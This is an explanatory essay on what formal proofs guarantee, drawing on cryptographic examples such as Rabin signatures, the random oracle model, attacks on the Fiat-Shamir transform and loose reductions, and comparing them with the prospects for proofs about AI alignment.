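# What formal guarantees can and cannot deliver for AI alignment

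## What a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a theorem that a system has a stated property, provided stated assumptions hold. Mathematicians and engineers have proved such theorems about encryption schemes, digital signatures, operating systems, processor designs and neural networks. Some researchers also want them for AI alignment, and have proved a few. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work.

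Cryptographers have decades of experience with theorems of this kind. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) traces the practice to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy mathematically, gave an encryption scheme, and proved that the scheme met the definition if a certain problem was hard. Before then, people trusted a scheme because clever attackers had failed to break it. By 2004, roughly half the papers at the field's top conferences used the new approach, called provable security. Cryptographers still disagree about how much confidence it justifies. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes (2012) argued that it is often difficult to tell what a proof means in practice, and that old-fashioned code-breaking and sound engineering still have an important role.

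### The parts

Every guarantee starts from a system that people will actually run, such as the code in a browser or the circuit on a card. Nobody can prove a theorem about the system directly, so the theorem is about a model, a mathematical object that represents the system and its surroundings, including what each party can send to the system and what they see in return. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, gives the example of a model in which an attacker may submit any input to a decryption program and read the output, but learns nothing about the program's internal state. An attacker who can measure radiation from the equipment is outside that model, and a protocol that is secure in one model can be insecure in another.

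The specification is the mathematical statement of the property to be proved. Cryptographers call theirs a security definition, and it has to fix both what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Writing one can take real work. Rogaway's example is the pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. To make "look random" precise, imagine a program that receives either the generator's strings or truly random ones, and outputs 1 if it judges that they came from the generator. Its advantage is

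Pr[output 1, given the generator's strings] − Pr[output 1, given random strings].

A generator that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros is useless, and we can calculate how badly it fails. A program that outputs 1 exactly when it receives 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1.

The assumptions are what the prover takes for granted, such as that a problem is hard or that the signer chose the secret key at random. Some assumptions are idealized, meaning that they are known to be false of real systems but are adopted because they make a proof possible. The standard example is treating a hash function as a random oracle, a public source of perfectly random answers. The bound is the number in the conclusion, such as how much work an attack takes or how likely it is to succeed. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

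### A forger that factors

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key attach a number to a message, and anyone can check that number with the matching public key. In *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, Rabin (1979) proposed a scheme simple enough to show how most cryptographic proofs work.

In a simplified version of the scheme, the signer picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. To sign a message, the signer converts it into a number m below n and finds a square root of m modulo n, meaning a number whose square leaves remainder m when divided by n. If m has no such root, the signer alters the message slightly and tries again. The root is the signature, and anyone can check it by squaring it. Finding roots is fast for someone who knows p and q.

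Suppose someone writes a program that finds these roots without p and q, and so can forge signatures. Rabin showed how to turn it into a program that factors n:

1. Pick a random number k below n and compute m, the remainder of k² on division by n.
2. Give m to the forging program, which returns some square root of m. Call it k₁.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of k − k₁ and n.

The number m has four square roots. The forging program receives only m, which carries no information about which root was k, so half the time k₁ is neither k nor its negative. Exactly one of the two primes then divides k − k₁, and step 3 produces it. With n = 77 and k = 10, m is 23, and its roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11. If it returns 45, the answer is 7. If it returns 10 or 67, step 3 produces neither prime, and the procedure starts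 again with a new k.

This is a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Here the problem is factoring n, so nobody can forge unless they can do that.

Rabin also counted the steps in the reduction. If the forging program takes F steps, factoring n takes about 2F + 2 log₂ n steps. If the program works on only one message in a thousand, factoring takes about 2000F + 2 log₂ n. So if factoring n needs 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem rules out such a forger only if it takes fewer than about 2⁶⁹ steps. The factor of 2000 is a tightness gap, the amount by which a reduction weakens the guarantee relative to the hardness of the underlying problem.

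Damgård argues that even a loose reduction is useful because it rules out attacks that bypass the underlying mathematical problem. An older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with RSA, had no reduction. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke it by exploiting information leaked by the decryption program's error messages, and his attack did not help solve the mathematical problem behind RSA. Any reduction to that problem, however loose, would have ruled out such an attack.

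Rabin's own scheme has a different weakness, described in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). An attacker picks a random x and asks the signer to sign x². The signer returns a square root, and half the time the attacker can now factor n and recover the secret key. The attack is the reduction with the honest signer in place of the forging program. It does not contradict the theorem, which covers only attackers who cannot choose what the signer signs.

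Rabin had noticed the danger and suggested adding a random suffix to each message before signing. But Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that with the suffix, the proof that forging is as hard as factoring no longer works. They devised a scheme that avoids the danger and still has such a proof, a combination that had looked impossible. Their specification is also much stronger than Rabin's. An attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures, must still be unable to sign any new message.

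### Why the guarantees are conditional

All of this depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. A scheme based on a different problem would also need an unproved assumption. Anyone can check a signature quickly, and the unresolved P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is yes, forging is easy for every signature scheme of this kind, where "easy" means in time polynomial in the size of the key. An unconditional proof that a scheme resists all efficient forgers would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

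That question has been open since 1971, and *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) found it no closer to an answer in late November 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, settling an algebraic analogue of the question. Complexity theorists had considered this analogue a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

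Proving that P differs from NP would not be enough for cryptography, since it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard. Rabin insisted on this point. If forging a signature is easy for one message in a hundred, a thief can have a computer search for a payment order whose signature is easy to forge.

A few cryptographic guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard to solve. The one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, is perfectly secret however much computing power the attacker has. But the key can be used only once and has to reach the recipient secretly, so for most purposes cryptographers rely on the difficulty of a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve.

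A problem that a theorem assumes is hard can become easier without any change to the theorem. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that, in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure. The assumption that factoring is hard is therefore useful only if it specifies a key size.

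### Asymptotic and concrete statements

Many theorems give only asymptotic guarantees, which hold for all large enough parameters but provide no figure for any particular one. In cryptography, the guarantee is typically that any attacker whose running time grows polynomially with the key length n has a negligible chance of success, where negligible means smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c once n is large enough. It doesn't specify how large n must be. A concrete guarantee gives specific numbers, for instance that no attacker running for 2⁸⁰ steps succeeds with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰. The user has to decide whether those numbers are secure enough.

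Rogaway, who popularized the concrete style with Mihir Bellare, thinks the habit of stating results asymptotically helped drive theorists and practitioners so far apart that they attended different conferences. Rogaway also grants that the difference between the two styles can be overstated, because an experienced reader can usually extract a concrete proof from an asymptotic one.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how much the two kinds of statement can differ. On November 30 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, the mathematical objects underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that these problems could no longer count as hard for a quantum computer. That is a fair reading asymptotically. For lattices of a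 fixed rank (the number of structured components), the running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each component, which is far below exponential.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimated, however, that attacking even the smallest standard keys this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the attacks already known. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the two standards keep n at 256 and get their extra strength from more components. Aaronson noted in a later update, reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the number of operations is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advised users of the standards to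 do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but whether any improvement will carry over to real key sizes is unknown.

The other result is from October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the assumption that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes time exponential in the number of its variables. Many theorems in computer science assume it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the better of its two algorithms still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

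In AI, the word "guarantee" has a second use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses "asymptotic guarantee" to mean an argument that good enough performance in training implies approximate alignment.

### Five ways to fail

A guarantee can let people down in five ways, and each has an everyday counterpart.

- Proof error: the proof is wrong. Someone adds up the holiday budget incorrectly and concludes that the family can afford the trip.
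- Specification gap: the property proved is not the property wanted. A couple order a sofa that is certain to fit the living room, and it will not go through the front door.
- False assumption: an assumption does not hold of the real system. A cook follows a recipe timed for sea level in a mountain kitchen, and the beans stay hard.
- Weak bound: the number guaranteed is too poor to be useful at the sizes in use. A forecaster guarantees that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees.
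- Implementation gap: the system that runs is not the system in the proof. The architect drew fire doors and the builder never hung them.

Rabin's signatures had a specification gap because users wanted protection from attackers who could request signatures, and the theorem did not cover such attackers. Other cases are harder to classify. Damgård's attacker with the radiation detector could count as a false assumption (that nothing leaks) or as an implementation gap (the proof's model of the machine omits the radiation that the real one emits). Classifying them is still worth trying because the remedies differ. For example, checking every line of a proof by computer will expose errors in the proof, but it will not show that the theorem was about the wrong property.

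### What an alignment theorem would be about

For alignment, the system is a trained neural network. Rabin designed his scheme, a few lines of algebra, so that a proof would be possible, whereas nobody individually chooses a network's billions of parameters. An optimization procedure adjusts them until the outputs score well, and the developers can then see every parameter but don't know in any useful sense what the network computes. A theorist can try to reason about the parameters directly, or can model training instead, for example by assuming that it finds a network whose score is close to the best possible. The second approach relies on an assumption about training that may well be false.

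The specification would have to capture human intentions. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976, and the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues appeared twelve years later, even though the property fits in one sentence. The intentions of developers and users are vaguer. They depend on circumstances nobody has thought of yet, and different people intend incompatible things. A human reviewer's approval of the output is a measurable substitute, but it may not show that the output matches those intentions when people cannot check the work, and the definition of alignment includes such cases.

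An AI agent's surroundings are also harder to specify than a signature scheme's. A signature scheme receives messages and returns numbers, so a cryptographer can list every request an attacker can make. An AI agent with a web browser and a company's email account works among people and other programs that respond to what it does, and no one has a list of the situations it will encounter. Damgård remarks that even cryptographic systems often end up in contexts their designers never anticipated.

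Theorists have mostly responded by proving narrower claims, for instance that a small change to an image cannot change a network's label for it, or that a certain kind of agent has no incentive to resist being switched off. Whoever deploys the system then has to argue from the theorem to the broad claim by other means, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

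## The random oracle model and the Fiat–Shamir transform

Rabin's proof assumed that factoring is hard, which may well be true. Many later cryptographic proofs also assume that a hash function is a random oracle, but no hash function a computer can run is one. Cryptographers have relied on such proofs since the 1990s, and the schemes they support have mostly remained secure. But in 2025 three researchers exploited the difference between random oracles and real hash functions to make a commercially available system accept proofs of false statements.

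### Replacing the verifier's coins

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering random challenges. For example, suppose everyone knows that n is 77 and v is 23, the numbers from Rabin's scheme. The prover wants to show that they know a square root of v modulo n, without revealing that it is 10.

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 5, and sends a, the remainder of r² on division by n, which is 25.
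2. The verifier flips a coin and announces 0 or 1.
3. After a 0, the prover reveals r, and the verifier checks that r² matches a. After a 1, the prover reveals r times the secret root, here 50, and the verifier checks that its square matches a × v. (Both leave remainder 36.)

A cheat who doesn't know a root of v can prepare for a 0 by following the rules, or for a 1 by choosing the answer first and working backwards to a. The cheat can't prepare for both, because dividing one answer by the other would give a root of v. So a cheat passes one round half the time, and 80 rounds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰.

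This convinces only the verifier who flipped the coins. Anyone else may suspect that the verifier told the prover the results in advance. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed taking the coin flips from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short, random-looking string. The prover prepares all 80 values of a, hashes them together with n and v, and uses 80 bits of the output as the coin flips. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers. A cheating prover who changes any value of a gets a new set of flips. Adding a message to the hashed data turns the proof into a signature on that message.

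This method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, is now part of blockchains, cloud computing and the key exchanges that protect web traffic, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025).

### What the model assumes

Whether the transform is secure depends on the hash function, and proving anything useful about a real one is very hard. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a way around this, the random oracle model. Imagine that someone picks a function at random from all possible functions with, say, 256-bit outputs, and locks it in a box. Everyone, including the attacker, can submit an input and receive the output, and the same input always gets the same output. Nobody can look inside. The designer proves that a scheme is secure in this setting, then replaces the box with a real hash function such as SHA-256. Cryptographers call the replacement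 instantiation. (Some theorems about AI debate idealize a human judge in a similar way.)

In the model, the proof that Fiat–Shamir works is short, at least for the square-root example. A cheat who knows no root can answer at most one sequence of 80 coin flips for any given 80 values of a. The box returns a fresh random string for each new input, so each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The cheat can try again with new values, but the chance of success after Q attempts is at most about Q × 2⁻⁸⁰. Someone who makes 2⁵⁰ attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻³⁰. The designer can lower this probability by using more rounds. With 256-bit challenges it falls to 2⁻²⁰⁶, as Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* calculates.

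In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved a security theorem for the Fiat–Shamir transform in the random oracle model. Protocols with many rounds of challenges need an extra condition, because a cheating prover can also go back and retry a single round.

Arnon and Yogev (2025) point out in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that these proofs fix the interactive protocol before introducing the random oracle, so nothing in the protocol, including the statement being proved, can depend on the oracle's answers. With a real hash function, this independence is no longer guaranteed, because a function such as SHA-256 is a short program that anyone can put inside another program. A random function on 256-bit inputs has no practical description except a table with 2²⁵⁶ entries.

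Bellare and Rogaway knew that the assumption was false, and warned readers not to take a proof in the model as a guarantee about any implementation. Many cryptographers nevertheless came to believe a weaker claim, that such a proof ruled out structural flaws in a scheme. They thought any successful attack would have to exploit a defect in one particular hash function, which users could then replace with a better one.

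### A scheme that no hash function can rescue

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this weaker belief is also false in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998; journal version 2004). They constructed a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

The construction starts with a secure signature scheme and adds a rule. Before signing a message, the signer checks whether the message contains a program that correctly predicts the oracle's answer to that message. If it does, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise, the signer signs as usual.

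The rule is harmless with a random oracle because the attacker has to write the whole message, including the program, before seeing the oracle's answer to it. The program's output is therefore one guess among 2²⁵⁶ possible answers. But if the scheme uses a real hash function, the attacker can send the function's own code as the program. That code predicts the answer correctly, so the signer reveals the key.

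The designer cannot fix this by picking the hash function at random from a large family after publishing the scheme. Users need to know which function the designer picked, so the attacker knows too and can include that information in the message.

A more technical difficulty is that the signer has to run whatever program arrives. Every usable hash function runs in polynomial time, but no single polynomial bounds all their running times, so the signer would need slightly more than polynomial time, for instance n raised to the power log n. Canetti and colleagues solved this by having the attacker attach a short proof that the prediction is correct. The signer checks only the proof, which is fast. They used Silvio Micali's proof system, which derives from the Fiat–Shamir transform and is sound only in the random oracle model. The scheme needs soundness only in that model, because with a real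 hash function the attacker's prediction is correct and the attacker only has to prove a true statement.

Nobody would deploy such a scheme. Canetti and colleagues called it unnatural and did not suggest that any scheme in the literature had the same problem. But almost any cryptographic scheme can include the same rule and remain secure in the model, so a proof in the model is not enough to make a scheme safe in practice. The proof is correct and proves the right property, but it rests on a false assumption, which is one of the five ways a guarantee can fail.

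The three authors disagreed about what followed and wrote separate conclusions.

Ran Canetti concluded that the random oracle model is a bad abstraction. Every security proof leaves things out, such as the operating system and the network, but cryptographers generally believe that if an idealized protocol is secure, then some secure implementation of it exists. A protocol that is secure with a random oracle may have no secure implementation. Canetti was also troubled by the loss of reductions. Rabin could say that anyone who forged a signature could factor n. When a proof in the random oracle model reduces forgery to factoring, someone may still break the scheme once it uses a real hash function, without getting any closer to factoring n. Each scheme's security becomes a separate problem, which nobody has studied for as long as factoring. Canetti hoped that researchers would identify specific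 properties of random oracles that real functions could have.

Oded Goldreich thought that the inference from the model to the real world had never been justified, and that this should have been clear without a counterexample. He would allow the model as a sanity check, with designers rejecting a scheme that fails in it but concluding nothing from a pass. Because so many people misunderstood this, he suggested that researchers leave proofs in the model out of their papers for the time being.

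Shai Halevi asked why the method had worked so well, and rejected luck as an explanation. Another possibility was that the success was only apparent, because a proof in the model excludes the attacks that are easiest to find and the remaining ones might take longer to discover. This would become less plausible with each year that passed without an attack. The schemes in use might also share some unidentified feature that made them safe. Halevi would still "much rather" see standards built around schemes with such proofs than around schemes with none.

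These views are largely compatible. Canetti and Goldreich asked what a proof in the model establishes about an implementation, and the counterexample shows that the proof alone establishes nothing. Halevi also asked which of two schemes to standardize. A proof that rules out many attacks on one scheme is a good reason to prefer that scheme, even if the proof cannot rule out every attack.

### The argument from experience

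Practitioners kept using the random oracle model. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes their attitude as an agreement not to deploy schemes that do obviously stupid things. A signature scheme that gives its secret key to anyone who knows the code of SHA-256 has a visible back door that designers can delete. Green adds that protocols have failed because of bad hash functions, but almost always because someone found an ordinary defect, such as two inputs with the same output.

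Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the model in *The Random Oracle Model* (2015), a twenty-year retrospective. They argued that there was no evidence that the need for a random oracle in a proof points to a weakness in the real protocol. They also gave examples of designers who changed a protocol to avoid random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original did not have. If that is right, insisting on more realistic assumptions can make a system less secure. (Their criticism of provable security goes well beyond random oracles.)

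This is Halevi's point about the mirage, now backed by another 17 years of experience. That experience is only as broad as the range of schemes people were using. An ordinary signature proves a statement of a fixed form, such as "I know a square root of v", which leaves an attacker nowhere to put the code of a hash function. The 1998 counterexample needed a signer that would process arbitrary programs, and for a long time nobody had a practical reason to build one.

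Theorists meanwhile found counterexamples closer to Fiat–Shamir itself. Boaz Barak in 2001, and Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai in 2003, gave interactive proofs that are sound with a live verifier but unsound after the transform, whatever the hash function. These were still contrived, and Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind" would design a protocol that way. In 2019 James Bartusek and colleagues attacked a standard way of building proofs from hash functions, but only by putting a specially designed hash function inside it. Other researchers proved the transform secure for particular protocols with hash functions based on standard hardness assumptions. Arnon and Yogev judge that these results have limited practical use and that the constructions are often too inefficient.

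By then, blockchain developers had a reason to prove statements about arbitrary programs. A blockchain is slow because thousands of computers each check every transaction. An outside server can check a large batch and publish a short proof that it ran the checking program correctly, so the other computers need to verify only the proof. The server makes the proof with Fiat–Shamir. About five years before the 2025 attack, Green had warned that an old counterexample might become a practical problem in systems of this kind.

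### Proving a false statement

In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation was preparing a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir when used with Poseidon, a popular hash function. It asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, Rothblum objected that Fiat–Shamir was already known to fail for some contrived protocols whatever the hash function, and was startled that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of these protocols. He then began working with two of the cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov.

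*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a proof system based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. A prover uses the system to show that a circuit C produces output y on some private input w. A circuit is a program made of layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field, a number system such as the integers modulo a prime. A simplified form of the interactive version works as follows.

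1. The verifier stores a digest of C, a short string that identifies the circuit.
2. The prover sends the claimed output y and a commitment to w, which is a short string that ties the prover to w without the verifier having to read it.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r and compares outputs at r. If the output consists of two numbers, this means drawing the line that has the first number as its height at 0 and the second as its height at 1, and looking at its height at r.
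4. The prover and verifier work back through the circuit, layer by layer, until the claim about the height at r becomes a claim about the input. The verifier checks that against the commitment.

Step 3 catches false outputs because different outputs give different lines, and two different lines cross at most once. If the field has about 2¹²⁸ elements, a random r lands on the crossing with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸.

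After the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is the hash of the digest, the claimed output and the commitment. A cheat would like r to fall where the true line and the false line cross. The obvious approach is to compute r and then alter the circuit so that the crossing is there, but altering the circuit changes its digest, which changes r. Khovratovich and colleagues avoided this by writing a circuit C* that computes r itself. Given an input w, it does the following:

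1. Treat w as the digest of a circuit.
2. Compute the commitment to w.
3. Compute γ, the hash of w, the pair (0, 0) and the commitment.
4. Output the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by one, so C* never outputs (0, 0). The cheating prover claims that it does, and supplies the digest of C* as w. The verifier computes r by hashing the digest of C*, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment to w. C* hashed the same values, so r equals γ.

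Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the hash is 37. The true output is (37, 36), and its line has height 37 − X at X. The claimed output is (0, 0), and its line has height 0 everywhere. The verifier compares the two lines at X = 37, where both have height 0. The prover's remaining claim is therefore true, so the prover can follow the honest procedure from there, and the verifier always accepts.

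C* takes its own digest as input and computes r, so the attacker doesn't need to know r in advance. The attacker writes C* after learning which hash function the system uses, and can do so for any hash function.

A false statement about a circuit this odd is of little use to a thief. But Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to any program C and any false output y* that an attacker would like to prove. They built a circuit that gives the same output as C on every input, and for which a cheat can nevertheless prove that the output was y*. The circuit first runs C to get the true output y. It then computes a number γ and passes four values to a last step:

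(γ, γ − 1, y, y*).

The last step outputs y* if the first two values are equal, and y if the first is larger by one. In a real run the first is always larger by one, so the output is y. The cheating prover claims that the four values were (0, 0, y, y*), from which the last step does produce y*. The circuit simulates this part of the proof, including the hashes, to find the challenge at which the verifier will compare the real list with the false one. It then sets γ so that the two lists agree at that challenge.

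A transaction checker with this addition would pass every test its users ran, because its outputs are all correct. The users would have to read the code to find the problem.

### Which claim the attack refutes

The attack refutes the unproved assumption that GKR stays sound when a good hash function replaces the random oracle. Here again the assumption itself is false, so a stronger hash function would not help. GKR is still sound with a live verifier, who picks r after the prover has committed to everything. The theorem about Fiat–Shamir in the random oracle model also still holds, and the attack doesn't apply there because C* has to contain the hash function's code and a random oracle has no code.

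The attacker must get C* accepted as the circuit that the proofs are about, and the system must allow circuits with enough successive layers to compute both the hash and the commitment. The attacker does not need unusual computing power or secret information.

It is difficult to get C* accepted if everyone uses one published circuit that many people have read, but easier if the system accepts programs from strangers. Khovratovich and colleagues also sketched attacks in which the agreed circuit is an ordinary interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, and the malicious code arrives as part of the prover's private input. A version for any hash function and commitment scheme needs an impractically deep circuit. A version that takes less computation works only with commitment schemes in which adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. So checking that the agreed circuit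 contains no hash function is not always enough.

The company Polyhedra offered a version of the vulnerable proof system under the name Expander. The researchers notified Polyhedra in late January 2025, before publishing, and it quickly released a patch based on a countermeasure from their paper, which keeps the circuits too shallow to compute the hash function. Developers can make the hash function deeper, for instance by applying it repeatedly, or have the prover commit to some intermediate values so that the circuit can be shallower. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on a system with this protection, but they call its security an open question.

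### How worried cryptographers were

Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), found the result exciting in theory but expected no practical break from it, and considered the situation still "highly contrived". Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a fantastic result, but told Quanta Magazine that people were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part for real use, since other programs would be more efficient. Thaler worried more in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir code, but did not want to leave the larger question unresolved.

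Canetti thought the attack was probably serious. Programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and in a complicated program a reviewer could miss the malicious part. Eylon Yogev believed that thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

Much of the disagreement is about software review, and mathematics cannot settle it. Thaler's efficiency argument works when people choose the best available program, but it is weaker when an insider slips a change into a program already in use. In Green's best case, developers must look for one more kind of back door in code they should be auditing anyway. In a worse case, attackers could disguise the back door so well that no audit would find it. In the worst case, the flaw would spread between programs. Blockchain developers often combine thousands of proofs by proving that they checked them all, so one malicious program might undermine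 the proofs about honest ones. Green did not think this could happen but could not rule it out.

The attack also narrows the argument from experience. The record that Koblitz and Menezes cited ten years earlier still counts in favour of ordinary signatures, where an attacker cannot insert a program into the statement. It is much less reassuring about systems that prove statements about arbitrary programs, because those systems are newer and allow the insertion that the attack exploits.

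### Repairs and further attacks

A month after the attack appeared, Arnon and Yogev argued that keeping circuits simpler than the hash function is impractical. The verifier has to compute the hash, so if the hash takes more work than the circuit, the verifier might as well run the circuit instead of checking the proof.

Their alternative, called XFS, makes the challenge slow to compute but quick to check. The prover hashes the statement and the commitment to obtain a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes everything again with the solution included to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than a circuit like C* contains, so the circuit cannot solve it. A cheating prover cannot pass the solution to the circuit through w either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to w, and changing w changes the puzzle.

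Arnon and Yogev have the prover build a large tree of hashes from the puzzle and reveal λ entries chosen at random. Someone who does at most a quarter of the required hashing after seeing the puzzle succeeds with probability at most (t + 1)/2^λ, where t is the total number of hashes they compute, including any computed before the puzzle arrived. Bitcoin's puzzles would not be suitable, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

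To analyse XFS, Arnon and Yogev changed the random oracle model so that circuits can query the oracle too. The new model is a better idealization because attacks of this kind on the ordinary transform work inside it. XFS is provably secure in this model for a certain class of three-message protocols. But the model is still an idealization, and the theorem does not cover GKR, because GKR needs a short description of the circuit and a circuit with random oracle queries would not have one. Arnon and Yogev treat their result as evidence that XFS protects GKR, and they also describe contrived protocols that XFS fails to protect.

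*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that convert a program into a list of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. If the first challenge comes from hashing the program, and the conversion is flexible enough, an attacker who writes the program can prove false statements. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi also proved that a simple change, hashing the equations themselves, removes this weakness. The system is then as sound as the same protocol would be if the equations had not come from a program.

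Thaler's concern about ordinary bugs also proved justified. The security firm OtterSec (2026) described in March how it had broken six systems for proving that programs ran correctly, by exploiting mistakes in how their developers had implemented Fiat–Shamir. A correct implementation hashes every value that affects a check before it computes the challenge for that check. If an implementation leaves one out, the prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge. In the square-root example, this would be like choosing *a* after the coin flip, which lets a cheat pass every round. An attacker can exploit these mistakes without getting anyone to accept a malicious circuit.

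That same month, Orrù (2026) set out a generic procedure for the transform in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft for the Crypto Forum, a research group that works on cryptography for the internet. Software that follows this procedure absorbs each value into a running internal state and draws the challenges from that state. A shared procedure may help developers make fewer mistakes about what to hash and when. It would not by itself stop the attack on GKR, because a sufficiently deep circuit can carry out the procedure too.

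## Security proofs whose bounds are too weak for the keys in use

In cryptography, a weak bound usually comes from a loose reduction. Cryptographers have calculated how much security several well-known reductions lose at the key sizes people use, and found that some still guarantee a lot while others guarantee nothing.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a program that breaks a scheme takes T steps and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a program that solves the hard problem in T′ steps with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, define the tightness gap as

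(T′ε) / (Tε′).

A program that takes T steps and succeeds with probability ε needs about T/ε steps per success, so one that works one time in ten needs about 10T. The formula defines the gap as the steps per success for solving the problem this way, T′/ε′, divided by the steps per success for breaking the scheme, T/ε. The factor of 2000 in Rabin's example shrinks to 2 by this formula, because a forger that works on one message in a thousand already needs a thousand tries per success.

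A reduction with a gap close to 1 is tight. With a gap of 2⁴⁰, breaking the scheme could be 2⁴⁰ times easier than solving the problem. Cryptographers usually count in bits, where b bits of security means that each success costs about 2ᵇ steps, so a gap of 2⁴⁰ subtracts 40 bits. (Theorems about AI debate have overheads of a similar kind.)

### Full-domain-hash signatures

RSA signatures resemble Rabin's, but the signer takes a higher root, typically the 65537th, instead of a square root. The RSA problem is to find such a root of a random number y modulo n without knowing n's prime factors. In the full-domain-hash scheme, which Bellare and Rogaway analysed in the 1990s, the signer hashes the message to a number below n and then takes the root of that number. Hashing prevents the attack that defeated Rabin's scheme, in which the attacker chose the number whose root the signer computed.

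The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle. Someone who wants the root of y runs the forging program and supplies both the oracle's answers and the signatures the program requests.

1. Guess which hash query will be for the message that the program eventually forges, and answer that query with y.
2. For every other query, pick a random r and answer with the remainder of r⁶⁵⁵³⁷ on division by n. The root of this number is r, so r can serve as the signature if the program requests one.
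3. If the guess was right, the forged signature is the root of y.

The program can't tell which answer was y, because all the answers look like random numbers. If the program makes q hash queries, the guess is right one time in q. The running time hardly changes, so the gap is about a factor of q.

Attackers can compute hashes on their own machines, so q may be very large. Bitcoin miners together compute more than 2⁶⁰ hashes every second. NIST, the US standards agency, rates a 2048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security. Against a forger that makes 2⁶⁰ hash queries, the theorem therefore guarantees only 112 − 60 = 52 bits. This guarantee is empty because the forger needs more than 2⁵² steps just to make its queries.

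The same theorem gives a much stronger guarantee against smaller attacks. A forger that makes q hash queries, one per step, succeeds with probability at most about q²/2¹¹². This bound is 2⁻³² for 2⁴⁰ queries, but it reaches 1 at 2⁵⁶ queries and then guarantees nothing.

In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for the same scheme. His reduction marks a small random fraction of the hash queries. It answers a marked query with y × r⁶⁵⁵³⁷, so a forgery on any marked message, divided by r, gives the root of y. The reduction fails if the forger requests a signature on a marked message. If the forger requests s signatures, the best choice is to mark about one query in s. All s requests then avoid marked messages about 37% of the time, and the forgery falls on a marked message about one time in s, so the gap is about 2.7s.

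The guarantee now depends on the number of signatures rather than the number of hash queries, which helps because only the real signer can produce signatures, and the signer can count them. With 2³⁰ signatures, about a billion, the guarantee is roughly 80 bits.

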